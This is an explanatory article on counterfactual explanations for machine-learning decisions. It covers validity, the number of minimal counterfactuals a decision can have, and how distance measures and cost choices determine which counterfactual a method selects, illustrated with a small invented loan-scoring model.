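# When one model decision has many valid counterfactual explanations

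## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what makes one valid?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different about a case for it to receive a different decision. In machine learning, these statements explain individual outputs of automated systems, such as those that screen loan applications or estimate disease risk. In the standard example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with an income of £45,000.

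Such a system contains a model, which we can treat here as a function that takes a list of features (recorded facts about the case, such as income, debt and age) and returns a decision. Each possible combination of feature values is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary separates the points that get one decision from those that get the other. A refused applicant's input is on one side of the boundary. A counterfactual is a changed version of that input that is on the other side, so the model gives it a different decision.

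If h is the model and x is the actual input, a counterfactual is any input x′ for which h(x′) ≠ h(x). *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses this definition and notes that infinitely many such x′ may exist. For example, if an income of £45,000 is enough, then in most models £45,001 is too. The definition therefore comes with a cost function, which expresses that some counterfactuals are preferable to others.

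Strictly, x′ is a data point, and the explanation is the plain sentence that describes the change from x to x′. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) makes this distinction. Most authors use "counterfactual" for both, which rarely causes problems because anyone who has the data point can write the sentence.

### The original definition and its three aims

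Counterfactual explanation goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They define it as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other, stated values "and all other variables had remained constant". They say an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible.

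The clause about the other variables limits the claim a good deal. The sentence about the £45,000 income describes the model's output on one altered input and does not predict what would happen if the applicant found a better-paid job. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, their description of a software package for the statistical language R, point out that incomes do not change in isolation. A rise may come with a new position and more experience, and so with a higher age, and these changes may also affect the model's output. They therefore consider counterfactuals computed without causal knowledge unsuitable in general as recommendations, though such counterfactuals may hint at a direction.

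Counterfactual explanations appealed partly because people don't have to understand the inside of the model to use them. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network had 941 weights, and listing them wouldn't help a student understand the prediction. One student's counterfactual explanation is simply that, with an exam score of 34 instead of 39, the predicted grade would have been exactly average.

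They said such explanations should help the person affected understand why the model decided as it did, give her grounds to contest the decision, and show her what she could change to get the result she wants next time.

Understanding a decision here means only knowing some of the external facts it depended on. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals may not be enough for someone who needs to know how the whole system works.

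A counterfactual explanation can help someone contest a decision by narrowing the search for errors. A company may hold tens of thousands of records about a person. European data protection law gives her the right to correct the wrong ones, but correcting them does not show her which ones affected the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have secured approval, she can calculate her own ratio, see that it is already below that figure, and discover the error. But the bank may give her a different true counterfactual instead, and Huang and Grote think it simpler to let people check their records directly.

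Changing the outcome, which the literature calls recourse, depends on the model staying the same until the applicant comes back, which an explanation alone cannot guarantee. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) state this assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could commit by contract to honour a counterfactual for a stated period.

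These aims can call for different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking, since it concerns a new decision, and contesting as backward-looking, since it concerns an old one. Someone who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the decision would have changed with her race or gender, which she cannot alter. Someone who wants the loan next year needs a counterfactual based on features she can alter. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes. That seems right for discrimination but too strong as a general rule, since Aisha's counterfactual would have shown her both what to improve and where to look for a mistake.

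When Wachter and colleagues introduce counterfactual explanations, they write that a decision can have several, and they argue that a diverse set will often be more informative than the closest one alone. This is because a single counterfactual may involve changing a fact that is correct and that the person cannot alter, and leave out another that she could have changed to the same effect. They leave the question of what makes a set sufficient and relevant to later research, noting only that it would depend on such things as the person's capabilities and legal or ethical duties to disclose.

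### Validity and the other criteria

Since 2017 researchers have produced a great many methods for finding counterfactuals, and they judge the results by a fairly stable list of criteria. Five of them matter here:

- A counterfactual is valid if the model, run on the changed input, really does give the other decision.
- It is sparse if it changes few features.
- It is proximate if the total change is small, under some stated measure of distance.
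- It is plausible if the changed input resembles real data.
- It is actionable if the person concerned could bring the change about.

A counterfactual flips the model's decision by definition, but a method can propose candidates that don't, so the ones that do are called valid. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran one well-known method on test cases from three public datasets. It found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a dataset on obesity and 25 of 60 heart patients, which is under half in each dataset. Some authors therefore report validity as a rate. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines it as the share of individuals for whom the method's proposal achieves the desired outcome.

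A counterfactual explanation's validity depends on how the model behaves, so it can be checked by running the model on the changed input and looking at the output. The model doesn't have to be accurate or fair. Wachter and colleagues took their definition from a discussion in the theory of knowledge, and one of their examples is a person who trusts somebody because he is a Capricorn. If she had not thought he was a Capricorn, she would not have trusted him. That is true of her beliefs even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, "with a higher income you would have got the loan" can be true of a model that uses income badly.

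A convincing explanation of a model's decision also cannot replace running the model on the altered input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examined counterfactuals that language models produce to explain their own decisions, and found a trade-off between validity and minimality. By default, the models gave counterfactuals that were only trivially valid. They did not spontaneously predict how they would decide on the altered input, and prompting them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

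A counterfactual can be valid for one case without holding for others. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish two strengths of validity. Under Weak Validity, the change must flip the decision when everything else about the case stays the same. Under Strong Validity, the new values must rule out the old decision whatever the other features are. They illustrate the difference with a toy model that picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and her favourite activity. On a freezing day, the model picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Changing her favourite activity to skiing makes it pick the mountains, so the change is weakly valid. It is not strongly valid, because on a mild day the model still picks the cinema for a friend who likes skiing. According to their analysis, nearly all existing methods belong to a family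 that guarantees only Weak Validity. From here on, "valid" means weakly valid.

Unlike validity, the remaining criteria are matters of degree, and they do not all favour the same counterfactual. Sparsity and proximity are closely related. *NICE* (2021), which presents a method of the same name, treats sparsity as a special case of proximity in which distance is the number of features changed. Plausibility often conflicts with both. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with a refused applicant who has two routes across the decision boundary, both ending in valid counterfactuals. The shorter route ends at a combination of features unlike anything in the training data, while the longer one stays among realistic cases.

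Without a plausibility check, counterfactuals can be absurd. One of the loan counterfactuals in *NICE* has the applicant wait until the age of 140. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with data on law students, which coded race as 0 or 1. Their first search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. The network computes a score for such inputs like any others, so validity alone does not exclude them.

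Actionability depends on the person as much as on the data. An applicant can reduce her debt but not her age, and two applicants with identical records may differ in what they are able to do. Only recourse requires actionability. For someone contesting a decision, a counterfactual about a feature she cannot change may be the most useful one.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for using any single measure of these criteria, apart from the check on validity. Researchers who propose new methods tend to build certain criteria into the search and then report good scores on them. Stefanowski also notes that even very similar methods return significantly different counterfactuals.

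The usual scores also don't track what people like. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as understandability and sufficient detail, then compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including sparsity and proximity. Across all the explanations, only one measure correlated significantly with overall quality, and the correlation was weak (0.31). That measure gauges how much closer the changed input lies to its new class than to any other. The other six correlations were below 0.1. With so few explanations, the study could miss modest correlations, but it had enough to detect the strong correlation that a measure would need to stand in for human judgement.

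### A loan model small enough to check by hand

The examples below use an invented model in which a lender scores each application on four conditions and grants the loan at 4 points or more.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Income above £40,000 | 3 |
| Debt below £5,000 | 2 |
| Age under 60 | 2 |
| Savings above £10,000 | 1 |

The applicant meets none of the conditions, so she scores 0 and the model denies her the loan. The score depends only on which side of each threshold her figures fall.

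"She would have got the loan with an income above £40,000" is not a valid explanation, even though it is sparse and plausible and changes the feature that carries the most points. With that change alone she scores 3, and the model still refuses the loan.

If the applicant's income were above £40,000 and her savings above £10,000, the score would be 3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4 and the model would grant the loan, so this counterfactual is valid. Its change set, meaning the features it alters, is income and savings. Neither change is enough alone, because income gives only 3 points and savings only 1. This makes it a minimal change set, meaning one that flips the decision although no smaller part of it does. The lender could truthfully write to the applicant that she would have got the loan if her income and savings had been above these thresholds.

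But combinations other than income and savings also reach 4 points. If those changes are just as minimal, which combination is the explanation for the refusal?

On one view, the explanation is a single counterfactual, which the provider (whoever produces the explanation, here the lender) selects by some rule, such as taking the one closest to the applicant's actual situation. On a second view, it is a diverse set, meaning several valid counterfactuals chosen to differ from one another, so that the recipient can see more than one way the decision could have gone differently. On a third view, the explanation is all of the minimal counterfactuals together, and any one of them is only part of it.

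## Why does one decision usually have several minimal counterfactuals?

The loan model has only four conditions, so we can check every way in which the refused applicant could have got the loan. She has 0 points and needs 4. No single change is enough, because income brings 3 points, debt and age bring 2 each, and savings bring 1. That leaves combinations, starting with the six pairs:

| Features changed | Score | Decision |
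|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 3 + 2 = 5 | Granted |
| Income and age | 3 + 2 = 5 | Granted |
| Income and savings | 3 + 1 = 4 | Granted |
| Debt and age | 2 + 2 = 4 | Granted |
| Debt and savings | 2 + 1 = 3 | Refused |
| Age and savings | 2 + 1 = 3 | Refused |

Any three of the changes, or all four, would also get her the loan, but each of these larger sets contains a successful pair and so is not minimal. For example, changing debt, age and savings works, but the change in savings is unnecessary. She therefore has exactly four minimal change sets: income and debt, income and age, income and savings, and debt and age.

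The definition of a counterfactual explanation in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) also requires the set of features to be "irreducible", meaning that none of them is superfluous.

An irreducible set of changes is not always the smallest one. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes a university admissions model that rejects an applicant with a low test score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. She would have been admitted if she had passed the interview. A better essay would also have been enough if either her test score or her grades had been better too. All three sets of changes are irreducible, but passing the interview is the smallest.

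Many researchers would pick the interview. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) notes that people in the field typically assume smaller sets are more meaningful, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also looks for the sets with the fewest features. This preference leaves one answer for the admissions model but four for the loan model, because all of the loan model's minimal change sets have two features.

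### Substitutes and joint necessity

The number of minimal counterfactuals, four in this example, depends on how the features combine in the model. The easiest way to see this is to keep the points the same and change the threshold.

| Points needed | Minimal change sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income; debt; age; savings | 4 |
| 2 | income; debt; age | 3 |
| 3 | income; debt + age; debt + savings; age + savings | 4 |
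| 4 | income + debt; income + age; income + savings; debt + age | 4 |
| 5 | income + debt; income + age; debt + age + savings | 3 |
| 6 | income + debt + age; income + debt + savings; income + age + savings | 3 |
| 7 | income + debt + age | 1 |
| 8 | income + debt + age + savings | 1 |

If the lender required 8 points, the applicant would have to meet every condition to get the loan. She would have to change all four features, so there would be only one minimal counterfactual. If the lender required 1 point, meeting any one condition would be enough, so there would be four minimal counterfactuals, each changing one feature.

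The four changes are all necessary at 8 points but are substitutes at 1 point. More generally, a decision has a single minimal change set when every successful change has to include the same features. If there are two minimal change sets, neither can contain the other, because the larger one would then not be minimal. Each set therefore has at least one feature that the other lacks, and the features found only in one set substitute for those found only in the other.

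At the actual threshold of 4, whether one feature can replace another depends on which other features change. If an applicant raises her income, also changing either her debt or her savings brings her to at least 4 points. If she changes her age instead of her income, changing her debt brings her to 4 points, but changing her savings brings her only to 3. The pairs "income and savings" and "debt and age" have no feature in common, so an applicant who is told one pair can't infer the features in the other.

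A list of the most important features does not show whether they are substitutes or jointly necessary. Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate this with two small models that have three yes/no features, all set to "yes". In the first model, the decision changes only if the first two features both change. In the second, it changes if either of them does. Shapley values, a widely used measure of how much each feature contributes on average, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in both models. Someone who saw only these numbers could not tell whether she had to change one feature or two. She could tell from the minimal change sets, because the first model has one set with two features and the second has two sets with one feature each.

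The way a fact is stored in the data can also affect the explanations. For one refused credit application, Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three explanations: the loan amount was above average, the annual income was below average, or the upper and lower ends of the credit score range were both below average. The two features in the third explanation look like one fact stored in two columns. If the lender stored the credit score as one number, there would presumably be three explanations with one feature each.

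### How fast the number grows

Four is a manageable number, but it can grow very quickly. Suppose a lender uses n yes/no conditions of equal weight and grants the loan to anyone who meets k of them. For an applicant who meets none, any k conditions form a minimal change set. The number of such sets is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

If the applicant needs to meet 5 of 10 conditions, there are 252 minimal change sets, and if she needs to meet 10 of 20, there are 184,756. In the second case, every set changes ten features, so counting features does not help to choose between them.

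For an applicant who meets none of the conditions, the number of minimal counterfactuals is largest when she needs about half of them. If she needs only one of ten conditions, there are 10 sets, and if she needs all ten, there is one. The number also depends on how close she already is to approval. An applicant who meets 8 of 20 conditions and needs 10 has to add two of the remaining twelve, which gives 66 sets. If she met 9, there would be 11 sets of one condition each. A clear refusal can therefore have far more minimal counterfactuals than a near miss under the same model.

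For a model with n features, one decision can have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal change sets. The equal-weight model reaches this maximum when k is half of n, rounded down. The limit follows from Sperner's theorem, a 1928 result in combinatorics about collections of sets in which no set contains another. Minimal change sets form such a collection.

A short proof uses the orders in which the applicant could change all n of her features, one at a time. There are n! such orders. If a minimal change set has m features, then m!(n − m)! of the orders begin with those m features, which is a share of 1/C(n, m). No order can begin with two different minimal change sets, because the longer would then contain the shorter and wouldn't be minimal. The shares of all the minimal sets therefore add up to at most 1. A set's share is smallest when m is half of n, so the largest possible number of sets is C(n,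 n/2).

With four features, a decision can have at most C(4, 2) = 6 minimal counterfactuals, the number of pairs. The loan model has fewer because two pairs, debt with savings and age with savings, reach only 3 points.

### Decision trees have a lower limit

Some types of model have a tighter limit. A decision tree puts a case through a series of questions, such as whether income is above £40,000, until it reaches a "leaf" that holds the decision. Darwiche and Ji proved that a case cannot have more minimal change sets than there are leaves with a different decision.

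To get a different decision from a decision tree, a case has to reach a leaf with a different outcome. Only one path leads to each leaf, and the features that have to change are the ones whose present values would take the case off that path. Each leaf with a different outcome therefore supplies one candidate set of features to change. The minimal change sets are the candidates that don't contain a smaller one. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove that the number of minimal change sets grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree.

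Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, work through a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. It uses four yes/no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (a pattern in which each new shoot grows from the base of the last). Their example is a plant with all four, which the tree classifies as a Cattleya. Seven leaves of the tree hold the opposite decision, so there are seven candidates:

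- growth
- fragrance and leaves
- fragrance and flower size
- fragrance and growth
- leaves and growth
- flower size and growth
- leaves, flower size and growth

Changing growth alone is enough to change the decision, so the four larger candidates that include growth are not minimal. The three minimal change sets are growth alone, fragrance with leaves, and fragrance with flower size.

This limit is low only if the tree is small. The lender's rule of 10 conditions out of 20 fits on one page as a points system, but by Darwiche and Ji's result, a tree that reproduces it would need at least 184,756 leaves that grant the loan.

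Trees trained in practice are somewhere in between. Audemard and colleagues trained trees of unlimited depth on 90 public datasets and counted the minimal change sets for up to 100 cases per tree. Among the 12 datasets they report in detail, the highest median was 201 minimal change sets per decision. On one of the 12, about lending, the trees had about 2,600 nodes (questions and leaves together), and the median was 157 and the maximum 311. On another, the COMPAS dataset about reoffending, the median was 13 and the maximum 33.

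These counts are probably too high for our purposes, because the learning algorithm turned each numerical feature into several yes/no features. "Income above £40,000" and "income above £50,000" would count as two features, so the total could include two sets that both amount to "a higher income". Huang and colleagues warn about this problem and say one must reason about such features as a group. Grouping them could only lower the counts, though I would be surprised if it brought 157 down to one.

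The limit also makes the sets easier to find. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that listing all of them is feasible for decision trees. For models like the lender's in which meeting another condition never makes the outcome worse, it reports that the task is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in general.

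### When features can take any value

So far we have counted sets of features and ignored the new values. If we count changed inputs instead, even the small loan model has a practically unlimited number of counterfactuals, since any income above £40,000 works if savings are above £10,000. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) counts this way, defining the set of all possible counterfactual explanations as every input that gets the favourable decision.

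Most of that variety is trivial. No applicant would think of £40,001 and £40,002 as two different explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues give an example from earlier work of variety that matters. A model rejects a woman's credit application, and she would have been approved with three credit cards instead of five, with $1,000 of debt instead of $3,250, or with both a savings account and a retirement account. These changes require different actions and draw attention to different facts about her.

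For models with fixed thresholds, Darwiche and Ji remove the trivial variants by dividing each numerical feature into the intervals between its thresholds. For example, a tree that classifies irises tests petal width against the thresholds 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, which makes four intervals. The tree treats all widths within an interval alike, so they can be counted as one value. In the loan model, income has only two intervals, up to £40,000 and above £40,000.

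Even then, the features alone do not always determine the explanation. In Darwiche and Ji's admissions example, the applicant with a medium grade average would be admitted with a better essay and a high average, but still rejected if the average were low. "Essay and grades" is a minimal change set because some new values lead to admission, and the explanation has to include those values.

The harder case is a model without thresholds on single features, where a change in one feature can make up for a change in another. Suppose a different lender grants a loan if income minus twice the debt is at least £30,000. An applicant with an income of £32,000 and a debt of £5,000 is refused because her total is £22,000. She would have got the loan with an income of £40,000, with a debt of £1,000, with an income of £36,000 and a debt of £3,000, or with many other combinations.

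Whether a mixture is minimal depends on what "no smaller part of it" means. If we hold the new values fixed, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues do, the mixture is minimal, because neither an income of £36,000 nor a debt of £3,000 is enough alone. If we ask whether some other value of a single feature would have been enough, as Huang and colleagues and Darwiche and Ji do, the mixture is not minimal, and the only minimal change sets are income alone and debt alone.

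Asking about any value keeps the number finite and matches how we have counted so far. In the original loan model the two readings agree, since each feature has only one other interval to move to. But asking about any value ignores the size of the changes, and the applicant might find two modest changes easier than one large one. The number of minimal change sets is therefore better understood as the number of combinations of features that could have reversed the decision than as the number of things she could have done.

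### Two meanings of "Rashomon effect"

Researchers sometimes call this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same killing. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) use the term for the different counterfactuals that explain one decision, and write that a complex model may have thousands or more for a single case. The combinatorics above show that this is possible even without trivial variants, although the trained trees had far fewer.

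The term's older and more common meaning, which the statistician Leo Breiman gave it in 2001, is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. They trained seven kinds of model to predict who would default on a loan. All seven were right between 70% and 74% of the time, but they relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled the data on how much of their available credit people were using, the error measure for one model rose by 23%, while for another of almost the same accuracy it did not change.

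Pawelczyk and colleagues quote Breiman asking how we can tell which model is correct when several equally good models each give a different picture of how the data came about.

The loan example has four minimal counterfactuals even though the lender has only one model and we know exactly how it works. All four are true of that model. More data might help the lender choose between rival models, but it would not reduce the number of minimal counterfactuals if the model stayed the same.

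The two effects can occur together. If the lender had an equally accurate model that gave 2 points for savings instead of 1, changing debt and savings together, or age and savings together, would also reach 4 points, and the applicant would have six minimal change sets instead of four. From here on, the model is fixed, and "Rashomon effect" refers only to the several counterfactual explanations of its decision.

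## How do methods pick a single counterfactual?

Most methods for finding counterfactuals return one per decision. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) combined nine popular methods, only one of which returns a set by design.

The obvious reason to give only one counterfactual is brevity. The sentence about the £45,000 income is useful partly because it is short, and a list of 157 would not be. Giving one also resembles how people explain things to each other. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and reported that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. Stępka and colleagues add an argument from choice overload, citing studies in which people handled a few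 options better than many. Neither finding fully justifies giving only one, since "one or two" and "a few" would also allow a short list.

A method that returns a single counterfactual needs a selection rule, which determines which of the valid counterfactuals the recipient sees. The rule includes the distance measure, any constraints, the search procedure and how it breaks ties.

### Searching for the closest counterfactual

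The best-known rule is to take the closest counterfactual, the valid one with the smallest distance from the actual input. Wachter and colleagues search for it by looking for the changed input x′ that minimises this sum:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the score we want, and d is the distance from x, the person's actual input. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from x. λ sets the weight of the first term. If λ is small, the search may return an input that slightly misses the target but is closer to x, so the procedure raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

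For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and the applicants differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000. The MAD is the median of those differences, £10,000, so a raise of £5,000 counts as a distance of 0.5. The standard deviation would be about £69,000, almost entirely because of the applicant who earns £200,000. The MAD would still be £10,000 if that applicant earned £50,000.

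The formula fails for a yes/no feature on which most people have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. Such features need a different scale.

The search can also affect which counterfactual is chosen. It changes x′ in small steps that reduce the sum and stops when no small step helps, but a better counterfactual may exist elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. With too few runs, the "closest" counterfactual may still depend on where the searches started.

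### One student under three distances

Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with their network for predicting law students' grades. The student mentioned earlier, who scored 39 on the test, has a grade average of 3.1, and the network predicts a slightly above-average result for her. The counterfactual therefore describes what would have lowered the prediction to the average. They computed it with three distances:

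| Distance | Grade average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| (Actual values) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Each row uses the same network, student and target, but the first explanation is almost entirely about grades and the last is entirely about the test.

The reason is that the two features have different units. The published figures suggest that, for this student, one grade point affects the prediction about as much as 2.6 test points. She could reach the average by losing 5 test points, or by losing 1.6 grade points and 0.6 test points. Without scaling, the squared distance is 5² = 25 for the first option and 1.6² + 0.6² = 2.9 for the second. The method picks the second because the formula gives a grade point and a test point equal weight, although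 grades span a much smaller range.

If test scores vary ten times as much as grades, one grade point counts as much as ten test points after scaling. Measured in test points, the mixed option then has a squared distance of 16² + 0.6² ≈ 256, while the squared distance for losing 5 test points is still 25. The best combination is then a loss of about 0.1 grade points and 4.7 test points, which is close to the second result in the table.

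The small change in grades disappears in the last row because the distance now uses absolute values instead of squares. With squares, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the distance, so the search tends to spread the change over several features. With absolute values, every step in a feature adds the same amount, so the search tends to put the whole change into whichever feature moves the prediction most per unit of distance. This is why Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute values, which usually give sparser explanations.

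After the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, all three distances gave both Black students in the example a counterfactual in which the student was white.

### Each of the four loan explanations can win

We can assign each feature a penalty for changing it, use that penalty as its distance, and choose whichever of the refused loan applicant's four minimal change sets has the lowest total.

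| Costs of income, debt, age, savings | Income + debt | Income + age | Income + savings | Debt + age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 1, 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 | **2.5** |
| 0.5, 1.5, 1, 2.5 | 2 | **1.5** | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | **1** | 2.5 |
| 2, 1.5, age fixed, 2.5 | **3.5** | not allowed | 4.5 | not allowed |

With the first set of costs, the lender would tell her that she would have got the loan if she had been younger and had less debt. If changing income costs 0.5 instead of 2, the explanation involves income and age. If changing savings also costs 0.5, it involves income and savings. With the original costs but age held fixed, it involves income and debt.

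For any model, a method will select a given minimal change set if changing the features in that set carries a very small penalty and changing any other feature carries a large one. Every other minimal change set contains at least one feature outside the chosen set, so its total penalty is higher. Minimality therefore limits which sets can be selected, but the penalties alone determine which one is. A lender could exploit this by choosing penalties that suit it, but a lender with no such motive would still have to choose them.

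If a method counted features instead of adding up costs, the four sets would tie, and the explanation would depend on how the software breaks ties, perhaps on the order of the columns in the lender's data.

### Where should the costs come from?

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that scaling by the spread of the data is not a neutral way to compare changes in different features. In its example, one lender's data make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's data make it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could have got the loan with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. On the first lender's scale, $8,000 is equivalent to 1.6 years, so the extra year is the smaller change and the explanation is about her job, but on the competitor's scale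 $8,000 is equivalent to only 0.8 years, so the explanation is about her income.

The spread of incomes among past applicants doesn't measure how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more, even though both lenders' statistics are correct. Barocas and colleagues say that someone deciding what to do should judge a change by the money, time or effort it would actually take.

How hard a change is to make differs between people. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. If he needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, income may be the more useful feature to mention, although the move would reset his time in the job and so might not get him the loan. The lender can't tell from its records which situation he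 is in. Asking him would help, but he may not be able to list every constraint that matters.

I think this argument is right about recourse but weaker for contesting a decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that their distance corresponds to a simple statistical model of data errors, in which errors in different features are independent and large errors are rarer than small ones. Under that model, the closest counterfactual shows the most likely error that would explain the refusal. It doesn't matter how hard it would be for the applicant to earn more, because the question is whether the lender recorded her income correctly. But this use of the distance still assumes that errors are larger in features that vary more, which a lender would have to check. Wachter and colleagues call the distance a sensible first choice that should be refined for the person and the task.

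### Do people prefer the closest counterfactual?

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications each, with two counterfactuals per application, and asked them to choose the more acceptable one. The researchers picked pairs in which one counterfactual was closer by the ordinary distance and the other was closer by a distance that used their own estimates of difficulty. Participants chose the one closer by the ordinary distance in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, so closeness predicted their choices, but not very well. The rate might also differ for pairs not selected this way.

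The researchers' estimates of difficulty did worse, at about 36%, and the participants' comments suggest why. One participant would rather move from a private-sector job to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, the reverse of what the researchers had assumed. Participants also disagreed with each other. When two ranked the five features by how they felt about changing them, one put credit score second and the other put it last.

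In a second study with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues estimated each person's costs from her choices between pairs of counterfactuals. Their model also included a limit for each person on how far a feature could change before she would reject the counterfactual. It predicted 84% of choices. The result supports Barocas and colleagues' argument that costs are personal, and suggests that a lender could learn them by asking, although applicants would have to answer a series of questions before getting an explanation.

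In an experiment about learning, people performed better when shown the closest counterfactual than when shown a plausible one. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had people play a game in which they tried to grow a pack of aliens by feeding it a mixture of five plants. After every second round, players saw a mixture that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual and the other saw a plausible one, which here meant one taken from the model's training data. Among the 74 players analysed, the group shown the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, although the researchers had expected plausible ones to help more. The groups did not differ in how useful they found the feedback or in how well they could name the plants that mattered.

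This result may not carry over to loans. Players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they couldn't benefit from realistic counterfactuals. They also chose from zero to six leaves of each plant, so all five features had the same unit and were equally easy to change. The game therefore didn't involve trading off unlike features, which is the main difficulty in choosing the closest counterfactual for a loan.

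People also don't seem to aim for the smallest change when they write counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) compared people's edits to misclassified digits and doodles with those of algorithms. According to Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar's *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), people made larger and more meaningful changes, while the algorithms kept changes small. Satisfaction also depends on more than the size of the change. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings by 206 people and found that qualities such as completeness, fairness and complexity accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction, without counting feasibility and trust.

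### Choosing a compromise

If no single criterion is good enough, a method can look for a counterfactual that does reasonably well on several. Stępka and colleagues collect candidates from nine existing methods and discard those that are invalid or change features the person cannot alter. They then discard any candidate that is clearly worse than another and pick a compromise from the rest.

The third step uses the idea of dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The candidates that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. Here is an invented example with two criteria, where lower is better on both:

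| Candidate | Distance | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

B dominates D, so A, B and C form the front. A is the closest of the three and C is the most plausible, and dominance gives no basis for choosing between them.

Stępka and colleagues select the candidate nearest to an "ideal point" that combines the best value on each criterion, here a distance of 2 and an implausibility of 1. They rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 before measuring how near each candidate is. The nearest in the example is B, which is a quarter of the way from best to worst on both criteria, while A and C are each the worst on one.

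One procedure pools candidates from nine methods and selects one using three criteria: distance from the actual input, distance from real examples, and the share of neighbouring examples that get the new decision. For one person in a census dataset, the nine methods produced 82 candidates. Removing invalid ones left 77, and removing those that changed race, sex or native country left 59. Thirteen of these were on the Pareto front, meaning no other candidate was better on one criterion without being worse on another, and the procedure selected one of the thirteen. Across four datasets, it always found a valid and actionable counterfactual, and it had the best average ranking over seven quality measures. That ranking partly reflects its design, since three of the seven measures were its selection criteria.

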